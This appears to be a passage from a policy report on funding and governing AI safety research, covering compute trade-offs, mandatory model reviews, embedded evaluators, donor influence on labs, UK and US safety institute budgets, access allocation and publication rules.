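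Gan ranks sources of compute by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The ranking depends largely on how much of the capability research compute customers can use after the 18 months, when the developer no longer needs it for research. If they can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay then deprives them of a lot of service, so it is better to take compute from customers now. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45%, delay deprives them of little, and it is better to take compute from capability research. In the baseline, the ranking switches when customers' later share is 63.5%.

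A developer that already puts most of its compute into capability research also loses less by giving some up, because a cut of a given size delays that research less. Gan finds that when capability research takes more than 64% of compute, cutting it does less harm than cutting services to customers, even if customers could later use all the compute that the research frees. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that presumably went to safety and other internal work, but the developer could still be above the 64% mark. An ambitious safety programme also strengthens the case for cutting capability research, because each further cut in services hurts customers more. At three times the baseline limit on lost services, cutting capability research does less harm whatever happens afterwards.

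The paper's catastrophe figures come from a model with assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan calibrates the model to a worked example from the AI Futures Project and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer continues at full speed. Taking safety compute from customers, with more of it early in the period, lowers the chance to 51%. If the starting assumption is 25%, the chance falls to 14%. The better source of compute, customers or capability research, is the same in both cases, so that result depends less on the assumed risk than the catastrophe figures do. It still depends on guesses about how quickly safety research produces results. Gan also used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and was the only person to check the output, so the results need independent confirmation.

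A law based on this model would increase safety research inside developers, but it would not directly help anyone outside them. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, but a company can relabel capability research as safety research, and some projects really are both. Gan finds that a fixed safety share works reasonably well when safety work does not advance capabilities, and is a riskier commitment when it does.

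### Duties to let outsiders in

A legal duty can also secure access from an unwilling developer, which a grant or levy cannot. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency covered models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release a model if the government missed the deadline.

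The deadline means the duty would need a public budget. If the agency had enough staff for four reviews a month and developers submitted six models a month, two could be released each month without a completed review. The bill would give access only to the government, so a university team with a new lie detector would be no better off. Congress could require access for vetted researchers, but somebody would still have to pay for the vetting and the secure computers.

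Developers have started to offer some access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to host outside evaluators as the first of three steps to control the pace of development. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators.

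Embedding evaluators at AI developers is cheap and requires no new building. If five developers each hosted five evaluators at $300,000 per person, the total would be $7.5 million a year. But a developer can withdraw its pledge to host them, and an evaluator who works in its offices and depends on its goodwill may become less willing to criticise it. Public money could pay the evaluators' salaries, so that developers supplied only access. A law could set the minimum access and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators.

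### Donations and donor influence

The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab shows how much capacity companies can add. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, nominally up to two-thirds of the lab's resources. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* lists £100 million of compute and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million of model credits, access and technical support from Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to collaborate on research and may also provide access to its models.

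The real proportion may be smaller, because companies can value credits at list price. Nvidia's pledge of compute has the same problem. Credits also work only on the donor's models and cannot pay a biologist's salary. The promise of access may be more valuable than the credits, because OpenAI is offering its most capable relevant models, which the lab might not be able to buy.

A donor can influence research without giving instructions. A director who needs the donor to renew its credits next year may postpone a study that would embarrass it, and staff with free access to one company's models will tend to build their work around them. How much this matters depends on the lab's purpose. The AI Biosecurity Lab will begin with detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments, so it will mostly use the donors' models as tools. A lab that studied whether those models were safe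 would have a much more serious conflict of interest. For the same reason, not all of the Biosecurity Lab's £100 million should count as public spending on the safety of AI models.

People also move between government and the companies. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, points out that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the new lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Reid does not suggest that Clifford did anything improper. In a country with few AI experts, some will inevitably end up on both sides of a deal, which is a reason for officials to publish their contacts with former colleagues and stay out of decisions about those colleagues.

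Nvidia, which has pledged compute for UK safety research, has a different interest because it makes most of its money from chips and sells many of them to AI developers. It has little reason to protect a particular model, but it might dislike research that led to limits on computing power.

A government can reduce donors' influence by asking for several years of support in advance, so that a critical finding doesn't put next year's credits at risk. It can also prefer cash to credits and limit how much of a lab's budget comes from companies whose products the lab tests. None of this helps if the government relies on donations to avoid paying for the work itself, because the lab then has nothing to fall back on when a donor leaves.

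### What the UK and US governments spend

The UK's October 2026 budget includes an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not give the period this covers. AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint. The new money would raise this by about 60% if spread evenly over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one.

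The budget also provides £130 million for two projects to improve the country's cyber defences and £165 million for biosecurity, including the new lab's £100 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. If the unit shares its findings, it could provide the incident data that researchers lack.

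Little of this money is explicitly for assets that outside researchers can use. AISI may spend some of its £120 million on tools such as Inspect, which anyone can download, or on tests that only its own staff can run. The trade association techUK had lobbied for the increase. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomes the increase but notes that the government's plan for independent AI assurance has no dedicated funding.

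The American budget is much smaller. Congress's deal for fiscal 2026 gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years. If each specialist costs $300,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ about 33 and leave nothing for compute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times.

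Spending more has support in Congress. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, told a hearing in July that it needed closer to $100 million, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. He had proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money, partly because experts can earn far more in the private sector.

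By November, Republicans were hoping to pass a broader AI bill before the new Congress meets in January. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If the bill passes, Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of one of those bills, lists a proposed $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for CAISI.

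### Political control

Public funding makes an agency less dependent on companies and more dependent on politicians. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable shortly before the government restricted them, but its findings apparently had little effect on that decision.

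The Associated Press reports that some people expect closer ties to the White House to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Being close to decision-makers is useful for government testing. It is worse for a facility that outside researchers share, because they need to know that a change of minister or a quarrel with one company won't end their project.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will take another approach, as an independent non-profit with public funding and a scientific advisory committee. Such a body can hire and spend more freely than a ministry, but its independence depends on how it is governed and funded. If the government appoints the board and renews the budget every year, it can still put pressure on the lab. A fixed term for the director and a five-year budget would give the lab more protection.

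### Who gets to use an asset

The operator of a shared asset has to decide which researchers can use it, and several groups could reasonably claim a say. Scientists can judge the quality of a proposal, although they may favour people and methods they know. Officials can check that it serves the public, but may favour their minister's latest priorities. Developers know the most about the risks of exposing their models, but they also have the most to lose if a study finds problems with those models.

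The decision on each proposal can be divided so that nobody has to be trusted with all of it. Independent scientists would rank the proposals, and security staff would vet the researchers. A developer could object that a particular method might leak its model weights, but would have no vote on whether the research was worth doing. An independent official would decide whether the objection was sound and whether a safer method would do.

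For example, a facility might have ten places and 40 applicants. If reviewers consider five proposals outstanding, 15 good and 20 weak, the facility could admit the best five and draw lots for the other five places among the good ones. Reviewers can't tell the tenth-best proposal from the eleventh, and this method doesn't require them to. It would also allow the same comparison of winners and losers as UKRI's lottery for compute.

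Different assets need different amounts of control.

| Asset | Who could allocate it | Role for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Public test software | Nobody, since anyone can download it | Suggest and review improvements |
| Compute | Independent reviewers, with a lottery for close cases | None, unless they donate it |
| Secure access to a model | An independent panel, after security checks | Raise specific security objections |
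| Sensitive data | The same, with a privacy reviewer | Explain the data and identify trade secrets |

Reviewers have conflicts of interest too. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes a research scientist from Google DeepMind alongside academics and the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would lose much of the expertise, so it would be better for members to declare their interests and leave the discussion when a proposal affects their employer or is about a competitor. A scientist might be too hard on a study of their own company's models and too generous to a damaging study of a competitor's.

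### A consortium design for the United States

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a consortium of government, universities and AI companies, led by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on problems the companies face when deploying AI, and the companies would share the costs and see the results early.

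The memo combines shared assets with grants. It suggests that agencies use flexible contracts, prizes and small, quick grants. A fellowship would support young researchers and recruit others to run the quick grants. Together, the fellowship and the quick grants would cost about $40 million a year. Agencies could start a smaller version without new money by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance. Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect both basic research and the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact.

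The consortium addresses a secure facility's hardest problem, getting developers to supply models. But its incentives favour work that developers want, such as protecting their weights, over research on whether their models deceive people. Its intellectual property rules also favour companies, which would keep full commercial rights. The government could use the results for its own purposes, but smaller firms and universities outside the consortium might have to wait or pay for them. SEMATECH had the same problem when its members got new equipment a year before everyone else.

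Kraprayoon also co-wrote the 2025 expert survey, so the memo and the survey are not independent evidence for their similar priorities. The consortium would be more useful for safety research if independent reviewers set aside part of its access for questions the companies had not chosen.

### What users should publish

Public funding for an asset is justified by its benefit to outsiders, and much of that benefit is lost if users keep their results private. Selective publication can be worse than secrecy, because it misleads people. If 20 teams study a model and five find a serious fault, the true rate is 25%. But if the developer blocks four of those five reports, the public sees one fault in 16 studies, a rate of about 6%.

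A facility can prevent this by registering every study before it begins and requiring a public report within, say, six months of its end, whatever the result. The developer could see the report a month early to correct mistakes and repair dangerous flaws. The developer should not be able to veto the conclusions or decide alone what counts as confidential, as OpenAI could when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack.

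Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. A team that discovers how to make a model design a virus should not post the instructions. It can still report that the fault exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has repaired it, while an independent security reviewer decides how long to withhold the method. If the developer hasn't repaired the fault by an agreed date, the reviewer could tell other developers and governments, so that secrecy protects the public as well as the developer.

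Users who do not want to publish could pay the full cost of their time on the infrastructure. A bank that wants a private test of an AI product gets most of the benefit itself, so taxpayers have little reason to subsidise it. Its fees could fund free access for researchers who do publish, as long as paying customers don't take up the capacity those researchers need.

### Sharing assets between countries

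Governments can save money by sharing assets whose main cost is building them. If three countries each need the same $5 million testbed, building one instead of three saves $10 million, and the teams can compare their results. A fault in its scoring would affect all three countries, so it makes sense for them to share the software and environment but each write some of the tests. Sharing secret tests requires more care, because each new holder could leak them.

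The Alignment Project shows that countries can share research funding. Its funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, and its first grants went to projects in eight countries. Compute is politically harder to share because giving time to a foreign team leaves less for domestic ones. A country with spare capacity one month could lend it in exchange for computing time in another month.

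Access to closed models depends on the developer's home government as well as the developer. In the UK budget, the Treasury presents its AI package as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, but the new biosecurity lab will rely on credits and access from two American companies. Shortly before, in September, AISI had learned how quickly American policy could affect its own access. An agreement between governments could at least guarantee that projects already under way can finish.

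The UK can offer AISI's testing in return. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that American developers and their users are worse off when British testers can't examine a model, which gives the US government a selfish reason to keep sharing. It doesn't prove that AISI's testers are better, since CAISI may report its findings in secret.
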